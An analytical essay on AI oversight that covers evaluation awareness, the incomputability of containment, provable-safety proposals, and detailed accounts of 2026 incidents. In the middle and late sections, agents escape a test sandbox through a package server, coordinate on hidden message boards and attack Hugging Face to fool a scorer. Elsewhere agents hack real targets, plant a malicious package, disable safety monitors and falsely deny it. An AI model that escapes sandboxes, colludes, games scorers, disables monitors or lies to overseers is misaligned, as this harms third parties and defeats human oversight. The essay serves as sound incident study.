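The awareness also seems to concentrate where it does most damage. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, privately considered that it might be under test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. That share rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with high autonomy and discovering unethical conduct, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. (The 29%, 43% and 96% come from different measures, so they do not form a trend.)

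OpenAI has the same problem. Its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. He concludes that, without a change of course, people should assume future versions always know when they are being tested. Two models are far too few to establish that, though it may be a sensible assumption for anyone planning a test.

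Testers usually detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested by reading its written reasoning, a method that is becoming less reliable. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any steps, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Such a model could presumably also recognise a test without writing that down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's findings, that several properties that let people catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. Apollo Research (2026) had warned in May that evaluation awareness would become harder to detect as models improved.

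Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on more than tests in judging it very unlikely that the models it covered, including Mythos 5, were severely misaligned across the board without anyone having noticed. It argues from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the particular training these models received, and alignment tests. Each argument alone supported only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they are stronger, but only to the extent that they can fail independently. If the earlier models also recognised their tests, experience with them is weaker evidence too. The report lists undetected evaluation awareness among its limitations.

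Models also make the opposite mistake and treat real use as a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replicated a UK AISI evaluation in which Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In the replications, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A model's suspicion that it is being tested therefore weakens good results more than bad ones, which keep most of their value as evidence.

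One remedy is to draw the tests from real use. An operator can release a model to a few customers, watch it closely, and widen access step by step. The Institute for Security and Technology favours moving in this direction, with live monitoring and repeated authorisation. If the customers are similar, the first thousand real tasks resemble the next thousand, so the formula applies again. But the failures then have real consequences, which are tolerable for a badly drafted email and much less so for a break-in.

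### The containment theorem

A proof would not have this weakness, since a proof about a program covers every input, whether or not it looks like a test. However, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) makes a well-known argument that the proof people would most like to have cannot exist.

They start from the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no single procedure can take any program and any input and always work out, in finite time, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm detector would be such a procedure:

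1. Suppose someone has written Harm(R, D), which always answers correctly, in finite time, whether program R will harm people when it runs on input D.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm reaches its harmful step only if T stops. It therefore harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise it doesn't.
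4. Run Harm on HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T halts on I, for any T and I.
5. Turing and Church proved that no procedure can do this, so nobody can write Harm.

To extend the argument to superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best human minds, they assume that such a system could run any program a computer can run and would take the state of the world as its input. They call it containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would harm people and otherwise lets it act. That strategy would have to compute Harm, so they conclude that containment is incomputable.

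The proof is sound, but it doesn't depend on intelligence, and the same theorem applies to any phone that can run arbitrary apps. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that none will start a nuclear war. They doubt that this confidence would extend to a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it rests on what such a system might be able to do, which the theorem doesn't address.

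The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues more broadly that people cannot precisely predict what a system smarter than they are will do, because anyone who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as smart. Something like this is probably true, but operators seldom need such precise predictions. A weak chess player can't predict a strong program's moves, but knows that it will win and that the board software won't let it make an illegal move.

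In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. One of his arguments is a paradox about a perfectly obedient machine that receives the order "Disobey!" Whatever the machine does, it breaks the order. So no machine can obey every conceivable order, but an operator can accept one that replies that this order makes no sense.

His example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop is more troubling. A car that obeys literally stops in the middle of the motorway. One that looks for a safe place pulls over at the roadside, and one that guesses he needs a toilet drives on to find one. A car with still more initiative might take him to the gym without being asked, because it thinks he needs the exercise. As the car relies more on its own judgement, it avoids more stupid accidents but leaves the passenger with less control. This is a better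 version of Wiener's argument that complete intelligence and complete obedience cannot go together. It doesn't establish that control is impossible, though, since a passenger might reasonably accept a car that pulls over at the roadside.

### What the theorem leaves possible

Alfonseca and colleagues use a puzzle about very small programs to illustrate how hard prediction can be. Among Turing machines (idealised, minimal computers) with a given number of internal states, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols before stopping. In 2016 nobody knew for certain which machine this was even for five states, because about 40 machines seemed to run forever but nobody had proved that they did.

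In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining case and had a computer check the whole proof. Of the machines that eventually stop, the longest-running was one discovered in 1989, which stops after 47,176,870 steps. The theorem still holds, and there is still no method that works for machines of every size. But people found arguments for each machine in a limited collection, and an operator likewise needs to judge only the programs it intends to run.

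The definition of containment requires a controller not only to stop everything harmful but also to let the system act whenever that would be safe. A controller that stops some harmless things as well fails the definition, but many useful safeguards work this way. Linux, for example, lets users load small programs into the core of the operating system only after an automatic verifier has established that they will finish and stay within their allotted memory. The verifier rejects any program for which it cannot establish this, including some that would have done no harm. The theorem doesn't rule out a checker like this, because the checker is allowed to reject harmless programs. But people lose some useful programs as a result, and with a strict checker and a complicated system they might lose nearly all of them.

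Time limits also help. HaltHarm is hard to judge because T might run for any length of time before the harmful step. If an operator ends every run after an hour, the halting problem is no longer the obstacle, and the question is what the program can do in that hour. That can still be extremely hard to answer, since it may depend on how people and other machines respond.

Alfonseca and colleagues note that engineers already prove properties of restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling. But they think this approach is useless for superintelligence, because solving problems such as epidemics and poverty would require a system with powerful sensors and the whole world as its input. They may be right about the system as a whole, but it is less clear that they are right about the parts through which it acts. For example, a payment gateway needs no information about the wider world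 to block transfers above a fixed limit, and engineers can prove that it blocks them.

### Proposals for provable safety

In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that an AI system write a program together with a proof that the program meets a stated requirement. A small, simple checker would check each step of the proof, and the computer would run the program only if the proof held. Nobody would need to trust the AI system or understand how it found the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

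In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, described a more general scheme called guaranteed safe AI. It needs a mathematical model of the part of the world in which the system will act, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that shows that the system's actions will meet the specification in that model. Where a full proof isn't feasible, the verifier can produce an upper limit on the probability of harm. This limit resembles the bound from testing, but it comes from the model of the world rather than a sample of tasks, so a system cannot improve its result by recognising a test.

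For a long time the practical objection to these schemes was the labour they required. The team that verified seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, reported in 2009 that the proof had taken around 20 person-years. This objection became much weaker in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means turning an argument written for mathematicians into one that a computer can check step by step. Verifying software is a different job, with more cases and less elegant proofs, but progress this large will probably carry over.

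Proofs matter for operators who have stopped trusting their tests. Once a reliable checker has accepted a proof, the proof holds no matter what system wrote it or whether that system suspected it was being evaluated. An operator could therefore accept verified code from a model whose good behaviour it had strong reason to doubt.

Proofs about the model itself are much less advanced. A large model consists of billions of learned numbers, and no group of them corresponds to a requirement such as "do not deceive the user". Researchers have mostly proved narrow properties of neural networks, for example that small changes to an image will not change the label a network gives it. For now, proving a limit on what an agent can access is more realistic than proving anything about what it will try to do.

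Even a proof that limits what an agent can reach depends on the model of the world it assumes. A company might prove that no program inside its sandbox can open a network connection, using a description of the machine that includes the network card but omits a maintenance port an engineer added for remote repairs. The proof is correct for the machine as described, but an agent can still get out through the port. A test might have found the port by accident, so a company with a proof still has reason to test.

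The hardest part is writing down what "safe" means. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and mathematicians agreed on what it meant for more than 350 years before anyone proved it. Nobody has a comparably precise statement of "the agent harms no one". Alfonseca and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming, as a best case, that people could state a perfect set of control rules precisely. Their proof treats harm as an operation that the program carries out. Engineers can state and prove that a hospital pump never delivers more than 10 millilitres an hour, but whether that amount is right for a particular patient is a medical judgement.

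AI could help draft specifications, but someone still has to read the draft and decide whether it describes what they want, and for a complicated system it might run to thousands of lines. If they miss a flaw, the proof will guarantee only that the system follows the flawed specification. Wiener's bottle factory, for example, would have met its specification, which was to make as many bottles as possible.

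A precise specification can also expose a choice that people have not yet made. Srinivasan and colleagues gave agents a sepsis task with two exact requirements, and a proof system with the patient data could have shown that no program meets both. The agents would then have had a reason to stop before writing any code, and a person would have had to decide whether to raise the budget or accept more missed cases.

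## What did OpenAI notice before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026?

OpenAI tested its agents in a closed environment with one deliberate opening. Agents often need to install software, so the company let them use Artifactory, a server that fetched software packages from the internet for them. Most of the agents had no internet connection of their own. Between May and July 2026, agents found ways to leave one another notes on this server and to reach the internet through it. From 11 to 13 July, hundreds of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that the intruders were its own agents.

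Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's side of the incident comes from OpenAI. On 26 August it published a short account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report with a dated table of events. Three outside researchers published their own report the same day, but their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the company had detected and handled the agents' activity, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's word about who knew what.

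### May: notes on a server

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent kept looking for a way to complete it, and left a file on the server while trying unsuccessfully to make Artifactory fetch the files. On 12 May, another agent that needed a missing protein database left a note on the server asking any other agent to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began adding their own.

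The agents did not need to break in to do any of this, because OpenAI had given them a shared login for installing packages, and that login also let them write files that other agents could read. OpenAI had meant agents on separate tasks to work in isolation, and had apparently thought of the server only as a source of packages.

On 26 May, agents got the server to send requests to the internet for them, partly by using what they had read in the notes. At about the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using this improvised message board and found cases of unauthorized internet access. So before the end of May, people at the company knew that supposedly isolated agents could communicate and that some had reached the internet. OpenAI does not say which team this was, how it interpreted the discovery or whom it told.

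On the same day, other agents found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. They used the tokens to create a repository and run a small program on Hugging Face's service. OpenAI says this happened in an unrelated job and has found no evidence linking it to the July attack. Still, agents were using other people's Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before the break-in. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew this in May.

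Inaction also affected training, which continued through May and June. One of the models in training was the internal research model that later led the attack, and it learned in an environment where the message board existed and agents could reach the internet. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round the limits of their environment. As in a test environment, something may get out through a hole in a training environment, but the hole can also teach a model to look for others.

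### The alert of 27 June

By late June some agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which it must exploit to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, that proves it succeeded. On 26 June agents in one of these runs gained administrator rights over Artifactory and created accounts for themselves.

The next day a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries many connections to see which succeed, in the research network. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

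OpenAI gives no reason for that advice, so any explanation is partly guesswork. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so a port sweep may have looked like part of the test. Staff may also have believed that the agents were still contained. They evidently had not found the administrator accounts, which responders discovered eight days later. OpenAI has since said that agents' behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, which suggests that staff had no clear rule about when to halt a run. Staff may also have grown used to such notes after weeks without visible harm, a process that sociologists call normalisation of deviance, though nobody has shown that these particular people knew about the earlier notes.

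The responders already knew which agents were responsible, which test they belonged to and what they were doing with the server. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the alert was among the warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

### Repairs and a restart

Late on 4 July the agents' constant traffic brought Artifactory down. Monitoring raised an alert the next day, and this time responders found the unauthorised administrator access. They took the server offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July they removed the shared login from new jobs, blocked the functions that the agents had exploited, and rebuilt the server. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. As a side effect, the rebuild erased the message board.

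This was a competent response to a compromised server. But OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for it did not know about the message board or see what communication between agents might mean. An internal team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. Without that information, the leaders treated the problem as a security hole and closed it. None of the measures that OpenAI lists for those two days dealt with the agents, and nobody seems to have asked why the agents had been looking for a way out.

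About twelve hours after the new server came online, it refused three requests for outside addresses, which showed that the repairs were working but that something was evidently still trying to get out.

On 7 July OpenAI approved a restart, and researchers began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, some with budgets large enough to run for days. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, but does not say whether anyone repeated the tests after the rebuild. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the new server had come online, agents reached the public internet again. They got out through Artifactory, using a different flaw that nobody had known about.

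### The attack and its discovery

Agents rebuilt a message board on 8 July, this time by writing messages in folder names. On what became the main board, 53 agents posted more than a thousand messages in the first three hours. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face logins that users had left exposed, and on 11 July agents used such logins to start breaking into the company's systems. By the time Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, they had run their own commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. In one stretch of less than 13 hours, they went from a single machine to administrator-level access across several groups of linked machines.

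OpenAI did not notice the attack as it happened. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face blamed an autonomous system of agents running on a model it could not identify. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruders had reached any of OpenAI's data. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI's staff had investigated agents that had taken over a server, but nobody at the company seems to have connected those agents to the break-in.

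At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network by accounts linked to Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors, and took control of a machine underneath their test environment. Wiener had worried in 1960 about people learning too late that they should have pressed the off switch. OpenAI's response was quick by human standards, but too slow to prevent these actions.

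On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI announced its responsibility the following day. In the Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) counts the week's delay among the main findings because a similar attack on a bank or a hospital might do more serious harm.

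Stopping the model everywhere took even longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using the research model's family had ended, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits between late July and mid-August.

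The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each recording what a single agent did and reasoned, and soon had about 285, which still covered only a minority of the relevant agents. When they looked for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, they found only three in their set. OpenAI ran its own check and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of such messages. The company at first preferred to go ahead with this set and state the limitation, but it then invited the investigators back and gave them a much fuller set of about 1,300 transcripts. They repeated the test on 100 random messages and traced all but one to an agent in the new set.

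Their main figures are therefore fairly reliable for the days they studied. About 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on the internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The usual understanding in July, as in Fortune (2026), was that they were looking for the test's answers. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary for Redwood's readers, reports that within four hours agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any ExploitGym task. They had also read the scientific paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would reject a flag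 obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how a flag was obtained, so the agents could have submitted their flags on 9 July and passed.

The agents' motives overlapped more than this summary suggests. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check the labels in detail. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, still describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

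Agents often noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task, and a few refused to take part. But among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, and none that tried. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another concluded that it had no way to report anything outside. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had been researching ways to alter the records of their own actions, mostly to deceive the scorer, and that some small tests of this had worked.

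### The limits of the investigation

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, on topics such as the agents' reasoning and collaboration. They had agreed to cover 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The notes in May, the advice of 27 June and the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems therefore received little or no outside scrutiny. The investigators also could not run the research model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers, so they could not change one condition at a time to see what had caused the behaviour.

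OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited the investigators to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some drafting choices but not their findings.

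Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described an agent's change to a Hugging Face repository without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no case of the transcript-reading agents lying outright but said they might not have detected one.

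On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a shortened version of the report, were grateful for it but angry about the terms of the investigation. One said the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow, and asked why the investigation left out the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems. Another argued that the report should not count as independent, because OpenAI could redact it and the investigators need the company's goodwill for future access. This reader wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. A third pointed out that OpenAI had invited the investigators back twice.

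These complaints are more convincing about the questions the report covered than about its answers. OpenAI provided extra data that made the report more damaging to the company, which is some evidence of good faith. But the questions outside the agreement matter most for a study of oversight, especially who saw the early signs and why nobody acted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved. State officials may find out more about the people involved. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, and that other states had asked the company to preserve internal documents.

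### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that came from a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their own tasks.

ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, and Wijk and colleagues report the creators' estimate as roughly 30–40% of the target programs. OpenAI's researchers could have learned from the creators that many agents would face a task with no honest solution.

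OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and it allowed some agents far more reasoning than customers can buy, to measure the most they could do. The more reasoning an agent could use, the more likely it was to end up on the message board. Agents were then partly persuaded by one another's messages. In one case, an agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Agents also influenced one another in Vaid's experiments, where they copied a cheat.

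The explanation is convincing as far as it goes, but the word "outlier" describes the damage better than the behaviour. The combination of behaviours may have been rare, but each part was already present in training. The first notes came from agents working on ordinary tasks, one of which needed a file about proteins, weeks before the July runs began. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that both the agents' probing of their environment and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had increased during one run. In one training task, an agent broke into the place that held the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the program, and received a reward.

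Forlini notes that the explanation is incomplete because OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. The investigators saw what the agents received and report that the instructions clearly said an agent could use only the specified flaw and would fail if it used another method. Vague instructions are therefore an unlikely cause. The clear instructions may even have contributed, because the agents attacked another company to avoid failing.

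### Would the usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI says in its defence that the agents ran without the protections it applies to its products. For example, it switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests because they would have stopped the test. After the incident, it built an evaluation that counts how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in production. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI tested. Monitors that read the agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

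These results help a customer judge whether a product is likely to do the same thing, but they are less useful as a defence of the test. Filters have to be off to measure how well a model can hack, but a monitor that only reads the model's reasoning does not change the result. OpenAI was already using such monitors on most of its internal coding agents and many large training runs, but not on these evaluations, in which its most capable hacking models ran with reduced safeguards.

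The claim about the monitors also benefits from hindsight. While reviewing old transcripts, OpenAI improved its monitors at finding the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident. It is therefore not surprising that they do well on that incident, and they might miss a different kind of misbehaviour.

Even a better monitor helps only if someone acts on its alerts. On 27 June a tool raised an alert, and people investigated it and correctly identified the source, but the run continued. Had the reasoning monitor been running in July, whoever received its alert might also have let the activity continue. OpenAI seems to have recognised this problem, since it now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

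### An investigator who was surprised

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things that Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, had badly wrong when she started. She had pictured a few agents escaping separately, or several launched by one agent, but found about 1,200 separate agents working in large teams. She had taken press reports of agents "leaving notes" for a garbled description of the summaries that agents write for themselves, but the agents were using several busy message boards. She had thought the agents wanted the answers to their tests. She had not expected agents to take part in experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks so that the group could learn something, or to press one another to do it. And she had never seen agents put sophisticated effort into hiding evidence of their misbehaviour.

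Cotra studies this kind of risk professionally, so her list is good evidence that well-informed people outside OpenAI did not foresee the details. It is weaker evidence about what OpenAI could have foreseen, because she started from the company's brief first statement, while some of its staff had seen the message board in May. The person who selected the report for LessWrong's front page wrote that people had long predicted that a capable system might pursue a dull goal ruthlessly and deceptively, but that they personally had not foreseen details such as recruiters who talked other agents into giving up their own tasks. One reader of Cotra's post said the attack had not surprised them at all, and wondered why.

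Cotra also wrote that, compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected that within six months the strongest agents could probably set up a rogue deployment, meaning copies that run secretly inside an AI company and stay there. Later models might then join them, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take over its work.

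Readers pressed Cotra on how this would happen. One listed possible routes to a takeover, from a sudden robot coup to engineered diseases, and thought most would not be possible in six months. Another replied that her six months covered only the first step, and that control of the company, and perhaps of governments that depend on it, would come later. A third doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description. This reader thought the agents were just trying very hard to complete a task, and that communicating and hiding things had been useful for that.

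The third reader's description fits July well, since the agents' reasoning kept returning to how to pass their test. It does not refute Cotra, because agents that only wanted to pass a test still broke into another company. Her argument depends more on whether agents that put so much effort into fooling a scorer could also fool people. She thinks they could easily have done so if they had tried, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs of trying, so this is untested. Her 50% figure isn't measured on any defined scale and is best read as a sign of how alarmed she is. The six-month forecast is more useful, because by the end of February 2027 people can at least ask what the strongest agents can do.

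Another reader asked why OpenAI had not run the tests on a machine with no internet connection. Agents need software for many tasks, and the company had accepted a connected server as a compromise between security and convenience, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. That compromise became harder to defend on 26 May, when agents first used the server to get out.

### What was unforeseen, and what OpenAI disregarded

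The alert of 27 June was specific enough to act on, and it reached responders who could have stopped the run. They knew that supposedly separate agents were communicating and moving into the network. Stopping the run might not have prevented the July attack, because the model would still have had the same tendencies. But someone would probably have had to explain why the run was stopped before starting another, and that explanation would have included the message board.

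The team that saw the agents in late May had equally specific information, and OpenAI could have cut the server's route to the internet or given each agent its own login. Nobody outside the company knows whether the team lacked the authority to make either change, told someone who did nothing, or thought the matter was trivial. The company as a whole disregarded a warning, even if no single person decided to ignore it.

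The restart of 7 July is harder to judge. The leaders who had handled the outage had not heard about the message board, though colleagues had, so a fresh server with the known holes closed may have seemed safe to them. But they knew that agents had made themselves administrators of a server during a test, and they resumed the same test on a very large scale within two days of rebuilding the server. A small trial run, with someone watching the server, would have been an easy way to find out whether the repairs were enough.

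OpenAI did not need to foresee the surprising parts of the July attack to prevent it. The flaw that let the agents out was unknown before they found it, and nobody seems to have expected hundreds of agents to organise themselves into teams, or to attack another company to defeat a check that OpenAI had not installed. But agents had already used the same server to escape in May and June, so it was sensible to assume that it had other flaws. Cutting off the server would have closed the route, whatever the next flaw was and whatever the agents wanted to do once they were out.

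Hindsight makes all this look easier than it was. OpenAI has not published how many alerts its on-call staff handle, or how many involve agents behaving oddly but harmlessly. If there were hundreds of such alerts that month, letting this run continue was a more understandable mistake than if there were three. OpenAI's two documents of 26 August differ slightly in their verdict. The technical report says early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and the shorter account says they "should have". For the alert of 27 June, "should" is the better word, because the responders had already done the hard part, which was finding out what the agents were doing.

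## How common are such incidents, and what do they show?

Two days after OpenAI announced that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its hacking tests for anything similar. Within a day, it found three break-ins. In the first week of August, UK AISI, OpenAI and Meta also reported that agents had gone after real targets during tests.

### Hacking tests that reached real targets

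Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents that began as hacking exercises with a flag to retrieve, as in ExploitGym. Irregular, a security-testing company, built the exercises. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. But the machines did have internet access, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither company noticed.

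In one exercise, Irregular's made-up target company shared its name with a real web domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. In a fuller account in September, Anthropic (2026) reported that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

In another exercise, Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's new developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. If the model published a malicious package under that name, the company's machines would install it. To publish on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, it needed an email address, and to get one it needed a phone number. It tried and failed to find money for a phone number, but eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. It published the package, and fifteen real systems ran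 it in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that scanner to get into the company's database.

An internal research model scanned about 9,000 real targets and broke into one company's application. It then worked out that the application was real and stopped.

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems. Staff came across it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

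OpenAI and Meta had used Irregular too. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that a model had broken into a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. Meta disclosed the next day that its Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked an unnamed organisation. According to a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), Irregular had failed to block internet access in that test as well.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers seven models attacking simulated networks. UK AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look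 harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

The same agent tried to get real people, or their AI coding tools, to run files it sent them. It also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. According to OpenAI, its GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another company's agent had left in the open. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

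### Incidents outside hacking tests

In September Anthropic widened its search to milder incidents, including those in tests where Claude was supposed to use the internet. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* describes the results, which Anthropic published on 9 October. In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description. Its instructions forbade creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. The police system treated the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator.

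Other cases look like ordinary mistakes. According to ITmedia's news report *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in a form without submitting it, but submitted it because it wrongly expected another confirmation screen. A case involving Mythos Preview is harder to call a mistake. When a university's online analysis tool returned an error, the model looked for another way in, found a security hole, and ran its calculation on the university's server.

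Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact, and it has switched off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has checked its safeguards. Its report left out at least one incident. The New York Times found that an agent had submitted 20 US visa applications, as Punto Informatico's *Agenti AI fuori controllo* recounts. The applications were incomplete and went no further.

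Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) describes the incident in OpenAI's October disclosure, which happened during coding work inside the company. A researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn staff feedback from Slack into test tasks, and told it not to send any messages, to avoid leaks. A monitoring system flagged the work but could not save its reasons to the database, so the job stopped. The researcher asked the agent to fix the problem and start again. The agent delegated the repair to a second agent, which at first planned to keep the monitor's alerts. The original agent decided that "no messages" covered the alerts too, and told the second agent to turn them off. The monitor kept recording, but its warnings no longer reached the security team.

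Three days later, on 6 October, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had to rewrite a program to match an existing one that had no monitor. Another agent had warned it not to disable monitoring even temporarily. The agent Astra assigned to the job removed the monitor anyway, and changed a test that checked for the monitor's presence to check for its absence instead. When the user asked, Astra falsely said it had not removed a live monitor.

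OpenAI caught both cases on the day they happened and listed no outside victims. It had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off. It has since strengthened an automatic reviewer to stop agents from disabling monitors. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) quotes the company as saying, "We don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior."

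How quickly operators noticed varied enormously:

| Incident | When it happened | When the operator noticed | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems | January | August | By collecting transcripts for METR |
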